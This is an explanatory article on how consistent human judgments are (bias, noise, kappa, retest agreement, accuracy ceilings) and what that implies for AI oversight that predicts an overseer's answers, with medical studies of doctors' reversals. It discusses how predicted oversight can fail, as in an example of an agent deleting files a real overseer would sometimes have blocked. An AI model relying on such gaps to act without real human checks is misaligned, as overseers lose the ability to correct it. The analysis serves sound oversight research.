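# How consistent human answers are, and what that means for AI oversight that predicts them

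## Supervising an AI by predicting what a person would say

In predictive oversight, an AI system acts on a prediction of what a human overseer would answer, and a person answers only a small share of the questions. The term is a description, since the field has no settled name for the practice. The method is appealing because people are slow and expensive, and AI systems make many decisions. It treats the person's answer as correct, but people often answer the same question differently on another day, and two qualified people often disagree, so it isn't obvious what the system should predict.

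*Human in counterfactual loop*, an Arbital post by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes the plainest form of the idea. Its overseer is in the loop only hypothetically, whereas familiar schemes put a person "in the loop", giving the orders, or "on the loop", watching with the power to override. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a weighted coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. It sends a human the context and asks for a judgment only if the coin comes up heads, and the answer may arrive long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and it uses that prediction as if the human had said it.

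At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions consults a person about ten times, so the overseer can spend hours on a choice the machine made in a second. Any group could also serve as the overseer, and Christiano's extreme case is a whole democracy. He argues against cutting the consultations to zero, because overseers need to stay in practice and the predictor (the model that forecasts their answers) needs some real answers to learn from.

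Christiano claims that with a good enough predictor, any failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or "a failure that also would have occurred with human oversight". He argues that a weak predictor may miss errors a person would catch, but even then it won't fail by having different preferences from the person. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $50,000 grant for the project. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the summary, which also treats wrong predictions of the operator as the safety problem.

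That division works if the overseer has one answer to each question. Suppose an AI agent wants to delete a folder of old files, and the same overseer, asked afresh on ten different days, would approve on seven and refuse on three. The predictor forecasts approval, the agent deletes the folder, and the files turn out to matter. The predictor was not at fault, because approval was the best available forecast. Human oversight would also have allowed the deletion on seven of the ten days, but would have stopped it on the other three. Over a long run of such requests, a real overseer would stop about three in ten and the predicted overseer would stop none, so the two kinds of oversight behave differently even when no better predictor is possible. The records would not reveal this, because the overseer answers each sampled question only once, and a yes they would give every time leaves the same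 label (one recorded human answer) as a yes they would give only some of the time.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* states that all the remaining uncertainty would lie in the machine learning only if people answered questions about their values reliably and accurately. Christiano partly addresses this problem. He wants overseers to think for longer than a live decision allows, and he proposes recording the context of a decision and testing whether an AI or a person better predicts the conclusion of extended deliberation. That changes the target to a more considered answer, but it doesn't establish that this is a better target, and considered answers may vary too.

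Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, that the scheme is close to ordinary supervised learning in which people label a random subset of the data while the system runs. In two common tools, reward models and AI judges, people likewise answer a sample of the questions and a predictor answers the rest. To build a reward model, developers ask people to compare outputs and train a model to predict which output people prefer. They then train an AI system to score well on that model. An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs, and developers often tune it to match human ratings.

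Christiano's loop draws its questions at random from the real decisions the system has already made, which guarantees that the labelled cases resemble the unlabelled ones. Developers normally collect and label their data before deployment, so they don't have this guarantee. An inconsistent overseer is a problem for both approaches, because random sampling doesn't make the overseer's answers more consistent.

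### Bias and noise

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), treat judgment as a kind of measurement with the mind as the instrument. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. As Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out for an audience of cancer doctors, the two add up once squared:

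mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In an invented example, an AI assistant is about to send an email, and four human ratings of the risk are 4, 6, 12 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 20. The right answer is 5. The ratings average 8, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. Their distances from their own average are 4, 2, 4 and 2, so the mean squared distance, noise², is 10. Their errors relative to the right answer are −1, 1, 7 and 5, and the mean squared error is 19, the sum of the squared bias (9) and noise² (10).

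Averaging the four answers removes the 10 that comes from noise and leaves the 9 that comes from bias. In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman calls the "wisdom of the crowd" a poor name because averaging brings a crowd closer to the truth only if the crowd has no shared bias. How much noise averaging removes depends on how independent the answers are. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman gives the example of Google, which uses at least four independent assessors per job candidate. He says this cuts the standard deviation of error by at least a factor of two. The factor is exactly two for four fully independent assessors and smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes.

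Noise is easier to study than bias because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and his co-authors compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where the scatter of the holes is visible but the bullseye is not. This is useful for AI oversight, since often nobody knows the right answer to a hard question. However, answers that agree closely may still be far from the right one.

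The word "unwanted" in the definition matters too. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony explains it with the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, so at least one must be wrong. Film critics who disagree aren't wrong in that way. People who oversee AI systems may have to judge whether a command will erase the wrong files, which has a correct answer, or whether a joke is in good taste, which may not have one.

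### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise* divides the variation into three parts. Level noise is the difference in how severe or lenient people are on average. Stable pattern noise is the lasting difference in how particular people respond to particular cases. In the Contagious interview, Kahneman gives the example of one judge who is especially shocked by crimes against the old and another who reacts most to the mistreatment of children, or of cats. Such judges would rank the seriousness of the same cases differently. Occasion noise is variation in one person's answers to the same case as their mood, their fatigue or the time of day changes.

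Suppose the four email ratings came from two reviewers, each of whom rated the email twice. They also rated a second request, to delete a folder:

| | Reviewer A, Monday | Reviewer A, Thursday | Reviewer B, Monday | Reviewer B, Thursday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the email | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Delete the folder | 14 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Reviewer A's ratings average 9 and reviewer B's average 11. Each is 1 away from the overall average of 10, so level noise² is 1. If severity were the only lasting difference between them, A would average 7 on the email and 11 on the folder, one point below the average for each, and B would average 9 and 13. A actually averages 5 and 13, and B averages 11 on both. Each of these four averages is 2 away from what severity alone would give, so stable pattern noise² is 4. Each single rating is 1 away from that reviewer's own average for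 the case, so occasion noise² is 1. The three add up to 6, which is also the average of the noise² in the two rows, 10 for the email and 2 for the folder.

A predictor that is given the identity of whoever is answering can learn that person A is lenient and worries about deletions, but it can't tell from the request alone how A's answer will vary from day to day. If developers pool everyone's labels without recording who gave them, the settled differences between A's and B's views also look like random variation.

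The best-known measurement in *Noise* comes from an insurance company. Its executives wrote five realistic cases for underwriters, who set premiums for financial risks, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases independently, without knowing that the exercise was about variation. For each pair of employees who had judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. (Kahneman tends to say "about 50%" in interviews.) With a 55% difference, if one underwriter asks $9,500 for a policy, another asks $16,700, and half of the underwriter pairs were further apart than that. Executives had mostly expected 10% or less, and the median guess among 828 senior managers from many industries was also 10%. In a second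 audit, at an asset management firm, 42 experienced investors valued one stock from the same one-page description, and the median difference was 41%.

The insurance audit measured total noise. No underwriter priced the same case twice, so the 55% mixes lasting differences between underwriters with whatever each happened to think that day. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) offers the underwriters' prices as an example of pattern noise, which is only part of that total.

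A similar but more harmful mistake appears in the medical literature. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 14 studies, equates pattern noise with the variability of a single professional's decisions, although one of its own tables correctly describes it as an interaction between judge and case. Only occasion noise is variation within one person. In the review's own example, a doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer now always refers farmers with chest pain for a heart scan. That doctor would give the same answer if shown the same farmer's file twice. The habit is stable pattern noise, which can be seen only by comparing the doctor with others. The review's counts of "pattern noise" therefore aren't evidence of how often doctors contradict themselves.

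Formulas also vary. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, start from a formula for pattern noise that gives about 0.49 even when every annotator agrees that 60 of 100 statements are plausible and 40 are not. The formula counts real differences between the statements as noise, a defect they point out and try to correct. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, question whether noise in a population breaks down neatly into individual sources. In their simulations, it arose from occasion noise in the environment and not from noise in the advice people gave. The arithmetic of a complete table like the one above still holds, but their result is a reason not to read its components as separate causes.

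### Agreement, reliability and kappa

Few studies collect enough repeated judgments to separate all three kinds of noise. Most instead report some measure of agreement. Retest agreement is how often one person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and only occasion noise lowers it. Studies can easily overstate it, because people who recognise the question may repeat their earlier answer. Between-person agreement is how often two people give the same answer to the same question, and all three kinds of noise lower it.

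For ratings on a scale, reliability is the share of the variance, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things rated. In the table of risk ratings, the two requests average 8 and 12, which gives a variance of 4 between them, against noise² of 6. The reliability of a single rating from either reviewer is therefore 4 out of 10, or 0.4. For reviewer A alone, whose ratings centre on 5 and 13, it is 16 out of 17, or 0.94. For reviewer B it is zero, because B sees no lasting difference between the requests, even though B's ratings vary from day to day exactly as much as A's. Low reliability can thus mean that raters are erratic or only that the cases look alike to them.

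Kappa does for categories such as "approve" and "block" something that raw agreement does not: it corrects for chance. As *Beyond kappa* sets out, it starts from the observed agreement and the agreement two people would reach if their answers were unrelated but each kept using the categories at the same rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The correction can be drastic. Here two reviewers each judge 100 actions by an AI agent, in two invented batches:

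| | Evenly split batch | Mostly harmless batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 88 |
| Both block | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first approves | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second approves | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the second batch, each reviewer approves 93 of 100 actions, so they would agree on about 87 even if they chose which ones to approve at random. If instead they never blocked the same action, and each blocked six that the other approved, kappa would be below zero even though they agreed on 88% of actions. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through a similar case, with high agreement and a negative kappa.

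Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the complaint that kappa is unfair to experts, because two people who correctly recognise that most cases belong in one class get no credit for it, and because the formula's correction for chance assumes a kind of guessing that real raters don't do. This is a fair objection to comparing kappas across studies with different mixes of cases. In oversight, though, the rare blocked actions usually matter most, and in the mostly harmless batch the reviewers agreed on only 2 of the 12 actions that either of them wanted to block. Raw agreement obscures this. A predictor that approved everything would match each reviewer on 93% of that batch, more often than the reviewers match each other, but its kappa would be zero.

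## The best accuracy possible when a person's answer varies

A predictor can match reviewers more often than the reviewers match each other. Many people who build AI systems assume it can't, because they treat human agreement as the most a machine can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this assumption in well-cited papers, university lecture slides and prominent researchers' posts. They also report that Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen looked for evidence to support it in 2017 and found none. Instead, Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, across six papers, that beat the agreement between people. Some short algebra gives the actual limit.

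### Yes/no questions

Suppose an overseer says yes to a given question with probability p, independently each time. For the folder deletion that the overseer would approve on seven days out of ten, p is 0.7. Other questions have other values of p. A predictor can do no better than to learn p for every question and always give the likelier answer. It then matches the person with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average over all questions, written E, is the accuracy ceiling:

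A* = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

Two answers from the same person match if both are yes, which has probability p², or both are no, which has probability (1 − p)². Retest agreement is therefore

r = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

In the folder example, the person approves 70% of the time, so the best possible accuracy is 70%, but retest agreement is only 58%. Accuracy can be higher than retest agreement because the best predictor always gives the more likely answer, while the person sometimes gives the other one. A predictor that approved at random 70% of the time would match the person only 58% of the time.

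In general, retest agreement confines the ceiling to a range:

r ≤ A* ≤ ½ + ½√(2r − 1)

The proof of the left side starts with retest agreement on one question, which is p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p). Replacing the first factor of each product with the larger of p and 1 − p cannot decrease the sum. The new sum equals that larger number because p and 1 − p add up to 1. Averaging over questions gives r ≤ A*.

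For the right side, let d be the distance of p from ½. The likelier answer has probability ½ + d, so A* = ½ + E[d]. Retest agreement on the question is ½ + 2d², so r = ½ + 2E[d²], and therefore E[d²] = (2r − 1)/4. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so E[d] is at most ½√(2r − 1).

This upper limit has the same form as a result that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967 about the nearest-neighbour rule, which answers a new question by copying the label of the most similar old one. With unlimited data, the most similar old question is practically identical to the new one, so the rule amounts to copying one earlier answer, and its error rate approaches 1 − r. Cover and Hart proved that this error is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the best possible predictor. Substituting 1 − A* for R and solving for A* gives the limit above. Cover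 and Hart's proof assumed some regularity in the data, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gave two short proofs that hold for any distribution. Retest agreement is therefore the accuracy of a predictor that copies a single old answer, and a predictor that learns from many answers could be more accurate.

| Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
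|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% |

Both ends of the range can occur, for example when retest agreement is 0.68. If the overseer gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20% on every question, two answers match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the best predictor scores 0.80. If instead 64% of the questions are coin flips and the overseer is certain about the rest, two answers match on half of the coin flips and all of the rest, so agreement is again 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68. The best predictor then also scores 0.68, because no predictor can do better than chance on a coin flip. A predictor that scored 0.75 could still improve in the first case, but in the second it would already be above the best expected score through luck.

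Asking each question a third time doesn't separate these two cases, since all three answers agree on 52% of questions in both. Asking a fourth time helps, because the answers split two against two on about 15% of questions if every question is 80/20, and on 24% if most are coin flips.

Richie and colleagues tested the common belief by simulating two annotators (people who label data). Both labelled the same 100 test cases, each saying yes with a probability that depended on a single number describing the case. A simple model learned from 1,000 other labels, half from each annotator. Over 100 runs, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, and the model's kappa with them averaged about 0.35. With yes and no equally common, those figures mean agreement on about 58% and 68% of cases. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one annotator who answers twice.

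Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by making the annotators more consistent, giving them different thresholds for saying yes, and withholding from the model a second number that the annotators used. The model still exceeded human agreement when the annotators' kappa was 0.61, their thresholds differed a little and the missing number had a small influence. It fell short when the annotators shared one threshold, were highly consistent and relied more on the missing number. Richie and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the belief persisted, because most past models lacked much of the information people use and so did fall short of human agreement.

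The formulas therefore hold only if the probability p describes how the person's answer varies given everything the predictor can see. If the overseer opens the folder and the predictor sees only its name, even a perfectly consistent overseer will look erratic, and the predictor's ceiling can fall below retest agreement. Extra information can also raise the ceiling. If the overseer refuses more requests late in the day and the predictor receives the time, some of the occasion noise becomes predictable.

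### More than two options

Suppose the overseer chooses among K options, such as "allow", "allow with a warning" and "block". The ceiling is still at least r, by the same argument as before. The upper limit becomes

A* ≤ [1 + √((K − 1)(Kr − 1))] / K

To see why, let m be the probability of the likeliest option on one question, so that A* is the average of m over questions. The other K − 1 options share the remaining 1 − m. Two answers are least likely to match when those options are equally likely, so the chance of a match is at least m² + (1 − m)²/(K − 1). This expression curves upwards as m grows, so its average over questions is at least its value at m = A*. Retest agreement r is therefore at least (A*)² + (1 − A*)²/(K − 1), and solving the quadratic for A* gives the upper limit. With K = 2 it reduces to the yes/no formula. With five options and retest agreement of 0.68, A* lies between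 0.68 and 0.82. As the number of options grows, the upper limit approaches √r.

### Ratings on a scale

Predictions of ratings are usually judged by their correlation with the actual ratings, and the limit on this correlation goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in the early 1900s. We can treat each rating y as the sum of a lasting value t and passing noise e, where e averages zero and is unrelated to both t and the prediction. Reliability is the variance of t divided by the variance of y. Two ratings of the same thing share only t, so their correlation equals the reliability.

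A prediction x can also track only t. Its covariance with y is the same as its covariance with t, because the noise contributes nothing. But a correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations, and y has a larger standard deviation than t. This shrinks the correlation by the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is the square root of the reliability:

correlation of x with y = (correlation of x with t) × √reliability

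Even a prediction that tracks the true score t perfectly can't have a correlation with a person's ratings above √reliability. For reliability between 0 and 1, the square root is larger than the reliability, so a predictor can correlate with a person's ratings more strongly than the person's repeated ratings correlate with each other. With a reliability of 0.52, a disputed estimate for managers' ratings of their staff, the limit is 0.72.

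Averaging several raters raises the limit. The average of k ratings keeps the whole variance of t but only 1/k of the noise variance, provided the raters' noise is independent. If a single rating has variance 1, t contributes an amount equal to the reliability and noise contributes the rest. The reliability of the average is then reliability / (reliability + (1 − reliability)/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

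reliability of the average = k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

For four raters at 0.52, this is 2.08/2.56 = 0.81, and the limit on correlation rises to 0.90. The limit rises because the average is a steadier target, not because the predictor has improved. This helps only if the system needs to predict the average. An AI agent that must satisfy whichever reviewer is on duty still faces the limit of 0.72.

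Often each rater sees only some of the items. Researchers can then split each item's raters into random halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, using 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street scenes looked. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and the two halves' averages correlated at 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives a reliability of 0.525 for the average of all the raters. A predictor's correlation with that average is limited to the square root of the reliability, 0.725 (the paper's figure of 0.737 is an error). Photographs received 7.4 ratings on average, which implies a reliability of only about 0.13 for a single rating, so no predictor could correlate with single ratings at more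 than about 0.36. For the average of 20 raters, the limit would be 0.87.

Parkinson and colleagues tested a classifier that correlated with the average ratings at 0.26. A second version that scored 44% higher on a standard benchmark reached 0.25. They suggest that some shared external constraint limited both. Noise in the ratings can't be that constraint, since a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.725, but it may have made the two versions harder to compare. The confidence interval for each correlation ran from about 0.17 to 0.33.

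### How label errors hide real differences

Suppose now that every question has a correct answer, and that the labels are wrong on a random 20% of questions. A perfect predictor scores 80%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A predictor that is right on 95% of questions scores 77%: it matches the label on 76% of questions because both are right, and on another 1% because both are wrong. For yes/no questions with an error rate of e, the general rule is

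measured score = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

With a label error rate of 20%, every gap in accuracy between predictors shrinks to 60% of its true size. The predictor that makes no mistakes scores 80% and leads by 3 points instead of 5. Reading that 80% as "wrong one time in five" badly underestimates the predictor. On a small test, the worse predictor can even score higher. On 100 questions, these two predictors would typically disagree on five, and only those five labels affect the comparison. About one time in 17, at least three of the five would match the worse predictor's answers.

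Running the rule backwards to recover true accuracy from the measured score works only if the predictor's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with labels that are 90% correct. A perfect classifier scores 90% against them, but so does a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% that repeats every error in the labels and makes its own mistakes on another tenth of the cases. This could easily happen in predictive oversight, because a predictor that learns from an overseer's labels can pick up the overseer's recurring mistakes. It can't learn random slips this way, but they are often mixed in with the recurring ones.

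Agreement between people can also give an upper limit on their own accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The annotators' average accuracy against the unknown truth is then at most about the square root of their average agreement. If they agree on 68% of cases, they are right on at most 82%. For yes/no questions and two equally accurate annotators, the same assumption gives a tighter limit of 80%, by the formula for A* above. Agreement gives no matching lower limit, because people can share a bias.

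Xu and colleagues compare this upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy with a lower limit on a model's accuracy, which is how often the model matches the combined human labels. If the model's lower limit is higher than the annotator's upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. They conclude from this test that several models for judging sentiment and logical inference were very probably superhuman. The lower limit is valid only if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. A predictor that has learned its overseers' mistakes doesn't meet this condition, so its close agreement with them doesn't show that it is more accurate than they are.

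### Why probabilities are worth scoring

Accuracy treats a prediction as simply right or wrong. If the predictor gives a probability q that the person will say yes, squared error shows more. Code yes as 1 and no as 0. The expected squared error on one question is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This follows from splitting the gap between prediction and answer into two parts, the gap from q to p and the gap from p to the answer. The second part averages to zero, so when we square the sum and take the average, the cross term vanishes and only the two squared terms remain. The first is the predictor's error, and the second is the variance of the person's answers, which no predictor can remove.

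In the folder example, p is 0.7, and a prediction of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, which is the unavoidable part. A prediction of 0.51 has an expected error of 0.246, and a prediction of 1 has 0.30. An accuracy test would count all three as "yes" and give them the same score. Accuracy depends only on whether the prediction is on the same side of one half as p, while squared error also depends on how close the prediction is to p. An AI agent can use a close estimate of p. It might reasonably delete the folder without asking if the chance of approval is 99%, but stop to ask at 70%.

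Another advantage of squared error is that retest agreement, r, determines its lowest possible average exactly, whereas it gives only a range for the best possible accuracy. The lowest average squared error is E[p(1 − p)], which equals (1 − r)/2. With retest agreement of 0.68, it is 0.16, whether every question is 80/20 or most are 50/50.

### A named person or anyone in the pool

A particular overseer's answers are usually easier to predict than those of whoever is on duty. Suppose Alice always approves requests to send routine emails, Bob always refuses them, and each is equally likely to be on duty. A predictor can be right every time if it receives the overseer's name, but only half the time otherwise.

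More generally, let each person have their own p for each question. The ceiling for named people is the average, over people and questions, of the larger of p and 1 − p. For an unnamed person, the predictor can use only the pool's average p for each question. Averaging can cancel opposite leanings, and it can never make the likelier answer more certain than it is for individuals on average, so the ceiling for an unnamed person is never higher than the ceiling for named people. The two are equal only if everyone in the pool leans the same way on every question.

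The ceiling for predicting a named person's answer depends on retest agreement. The ceiling for predicting the answer of someone drawn at random from a large pool depends on between-person agreement, because two draws will almost always be different people. If retest agreement is 0.90 and between-person agreement is 0.70, the best predictor scores between 0.90 and 0.95 on named people and between 0.70 and 0.82 on random draws. A score of 0.85 would then be mediocre for named people but impossible, except by luck, for random draws.

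Ratings have a similar limit. In the earlier table of risk ratings, reviewer A's ratings have a reliability of 0.94, so a predictor could reach a correlation of at most 0.97 with them. For a single rating from either reviewer, the reliability is 0.4 and the limit is 0.63. Reviewer B's ratings have a reliability of zero, so nothing can correlate with them except by chance, though a predictor could still get very close to them by always answering 11.

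A third target is the majority vote, which can give a predictor a much higher score than comparing it with individuals would. Resnick and colleagues consider a classifier that always says yes to questions on which 60% of people say yes. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but it agrees with the majority of a panel about 65% of the time when the panel has three people, 73% with nine and 98% with 101. If people's disagreements reflect legitimate differences of opinion, they recommend scoring the classifier against each person separately and averaging the scores. They recommend the same for questions with a correct answer if missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one.

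Scoring a classifier against individuals still mixes their settled opinions with noise in their answers. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues developed a method called "disagreement deconvolution" that separates the two by estimating how consistent each annotator is before scoring the classifier.

### Noise ceilings in cognitive science

Psychologists and neuroscientists have the same problem when they test a model of the mind against variable human data. They usually report a noise ceiling as a range. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provides software that estimates this range for brain activity. In the paper's simulation, the model that generated the data scored within the range, as it should, though it did not match the noisy data perfectly.

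Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the idea to yes/no choices. They asked 100 people, in groups of ten, which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. For the lower end of the range, they predicted each person's choices from the majority of the other nine in the group. An ideal predictor would do better, because the majority in such a small sample sometimes differs from what most people would choose. For the upper end, they included the person's own answer in the majority. No predictor that gives the whole group one answer per question can beat this on the same data, because the majority is calculated from the same answers it is tested on. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, a brain-imaging study, uses averages in the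 same way and notes that the upper figure therefore slightly overestimates the true ceiling.

If 60% of people prefer the first sentence on a question, for example, the highest possible accuracy in predicting an unnamed person's answer is 60%. With groups of ten, the lower estimate of that limit averages about 55% and the upper about 65%. Larger groups would bring both closer to 60%.

On sentence pairs designed to make language models disagree, Golan and colleagues found that every model they tested except GPT-2 scored significantly below the lower end of the ceiling range. Noise in people's answers can't explain that shortfall, so those models had missed something predictable in people's choices. Reaching the range would have been less conclusive, because a model that does so may still have errors that this dataset can't reveal. This kind of ceiling also applies only to models that don't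 know whose answer they are predicting. A model that knew each participant's habits could exceed even the upper end.

### Errors in the estimates themselves

All these formulas take agreement or reliability as known, but in practice it has to be estimated from people who remember their earlier answers, get tired and change their minds. If true retest agreement is 0.68 but people remember and repeat their first answer on a quarter of the questions, the measured agreement is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76. The calculated upper limit on accuracy then rises to 0.86, although the true limit is still 0.80.

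Leaving a longer gap between the two sessions reduces this problem but allows real changes of mind. Suppose an overseer never wavers, but learns something between the sessions that permanently reverses 10% of the answers. Measured retest agreement is 0.90, which implies a ceiling of at most 0.95, yet a predictor that learned of the change could score 100%. Two sessions aren't enough to tell this overseer from one who wavers, but a third could be, because this overseer's new answers would not change again.

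Answers may also depend on what came just before them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (*Beyond accuracy*, 2020) use the same arithmetic of independent answers to compare the errors of people and image-recognition systems. They caution that question order affects people's responses and that people may make more mistakes as they tire. They recommend shuffling the order for each participant, so that tired participants don't all fail on the same late questions and seem more alike than they are. For the same reason, a person who answers the same list twice in the same order could seem more consistent than they are.

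Finally, sampling error makes the upper limit on accuracy uncertain. If a person answers 100 questions twice and matches on 68, the 95% confidence interval for retest agreement runs from about 0.59 to 0.77, so the upper limit could be between 0.71 and 0.87. With 1,000 questions at the same agreement rate, that range narrows to between 0.77 and 0.82. More questions don't make up for having few people. Putting ten thousand questions to three reviewers will show precisely how consistent those three are, but a fourth may be much more or less consistent.

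## Medicine: the same scan, slide or patient judged twice

Some of the best evidence on retest agreement comes from medicine. A doctor may read hundreds of images a month, so researchers can include an old one in a new batch with little risk that the doctor will recognise it. Sometimes researchers can also learn the right answer from the patient's later history.

### The same doctor, months later

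*How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed two experiments of this kind. In the first, 102 American radiologists each read 109 screening mammograms (breast X-rays) and decided which women to recall for more tests. Three to nine months later they read another set, which included 46 or 58 of the original mammograms. The typical radiologist changed their decision on 21% of the repeated mammograms. In the second experiment, five medical radiologists and eight chiropractors or chiropractic radiologists looked for serious abnormalities in 300 X-rays of the lower spine. They read all 300 again three months later and typically changed 13% of their answers.

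Retest agreement was therefore about 79% for the mammograms and 87% for the spine images. Both figures overstate the readers' consistency, because most of the images were normal. Radiologists recalled about 30% of the women whose mammograms came up twice. If they had recalled 30% at random each time, they would still have repeated about 58% of their decisions, so kappa is about 0.5. All the repeated mammograms came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years, so the experiment didn't measure how often radiologists change their minds about a real tumour.

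Consistency also depends heavily on the diagnosis. Forty-nine American pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They gave the same diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, and 84% of the time for benign tissue and for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. For atypia, in which cells are abnormal but fall short of cancer, they did so only 53% of the time.

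The distinction between atypia and carcinoma in situ matters to patients because a diagnosis of carcinoma in situ usually leads to surgery. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (2023) describes a larger study, with 115 pathologists and 240 breast lesions, in which they diagnosed carcinoma in situ in 17% of their readings of atypia. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists* (2024), a systematic review, found that for the lining of the womb, pathologists also agreed least on the borderline category, atypical hyperplasia, with agreement ranging from 7% to 98% across six studies.

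Surgeons also changed their answers when they judged the same 19 test cases a second time, in a survey that Rutkow published in 1982 and Dlugos and colleagues summarise. At least 20% of the answers changed on 12 of the cases, and more than 40% changed on one. Tossing a coin would change 50%. The surgeons also disagreed with one another, with more than 90% giving the same answer on only five of the 19 cases. They could agree when the case was clear, since more than 95% gave the same answer on eight of nine additional control cases. A reversal rate therefore depends on the cases as much as on the doctors.

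### Why doctors waver on the cases that divide them

Litvinova and colleagues explain reversals with the psychologist Asher Koriat's self-consistency model. In this model, a doctor looking at an image samples an odd number of cues and gives the answer that most of them favour. Suppose the doctor samples three cues, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. All three point the right way with probability 0.34 and exactly two do with probability 0.44, so the doctor is right with probability P = 0.78.

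When the same image comes back months later, the doctor draws a fresh sample. The chance that the two answers differ is 1 minus the retest agreement for a yes/no question:

inconsistency = 2P(1 − P)

In the example, inconsistency is 34%. It is highest, at 50%, when P is one half, and zero when the doctor is always right or always wrong. Sampling more cues makes the doctor more consistent. With nine cues instead of three, P rises to 0.90 and inconsistency falls to 18%.

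If all doctors work this way and are equally skilled, P is also the share of doctors who get the case right. When 98% of doctors are right about an image, each should reverse 4% of the time, and when the profession splits evenly, each should reverse half the time. The model therefore predicts that doctors reverse themselves most on the cases that divide their colleagues. If doctors instead held settled but opposing views, they would disagree with one another but never reverse themselves.

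The prediction held in both experiments, most clearly for the mammograms. How often doctors reversed their answers also varied more from case to case than from doctor to doctor. As predicted, doctors were also less confident about cases that divided their colleagues, and more likely to reverse answers they had given with low confidence.

The model treats all cues as independent and equally informative, and all doctors as identical. Litvinova and colleagues argue that relaxing these assumptions changes the size of the effects but not their direction. However, because the doctors are identical, the model includes occasion noise but no lasting differences between them. Two doctors therefore disagree exactly as often as one doctor disagrees with their own earlier judgment. Real doctors do have lasting differences, and the model can't show how large they are.

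### Wicked cases

The formula also applies when doctors are wrong more often than right. In some cases, which Litvinova and colleagues call "wicked", the evidence tends to mislead and most experts give the wrong answer. In such cases, gathering more evidence of the same kind makes a doctor more consistent but also more often wrong. If each cue has only a 30% chance of pointing the right way, a doctor who samples three cues is right 22% of the time and reverses on 34% of occasions, the same rate as in the first example. If the doctor samples nine cues, inconsistency again falls to 18%, but the doctor is right only 10% of the time.

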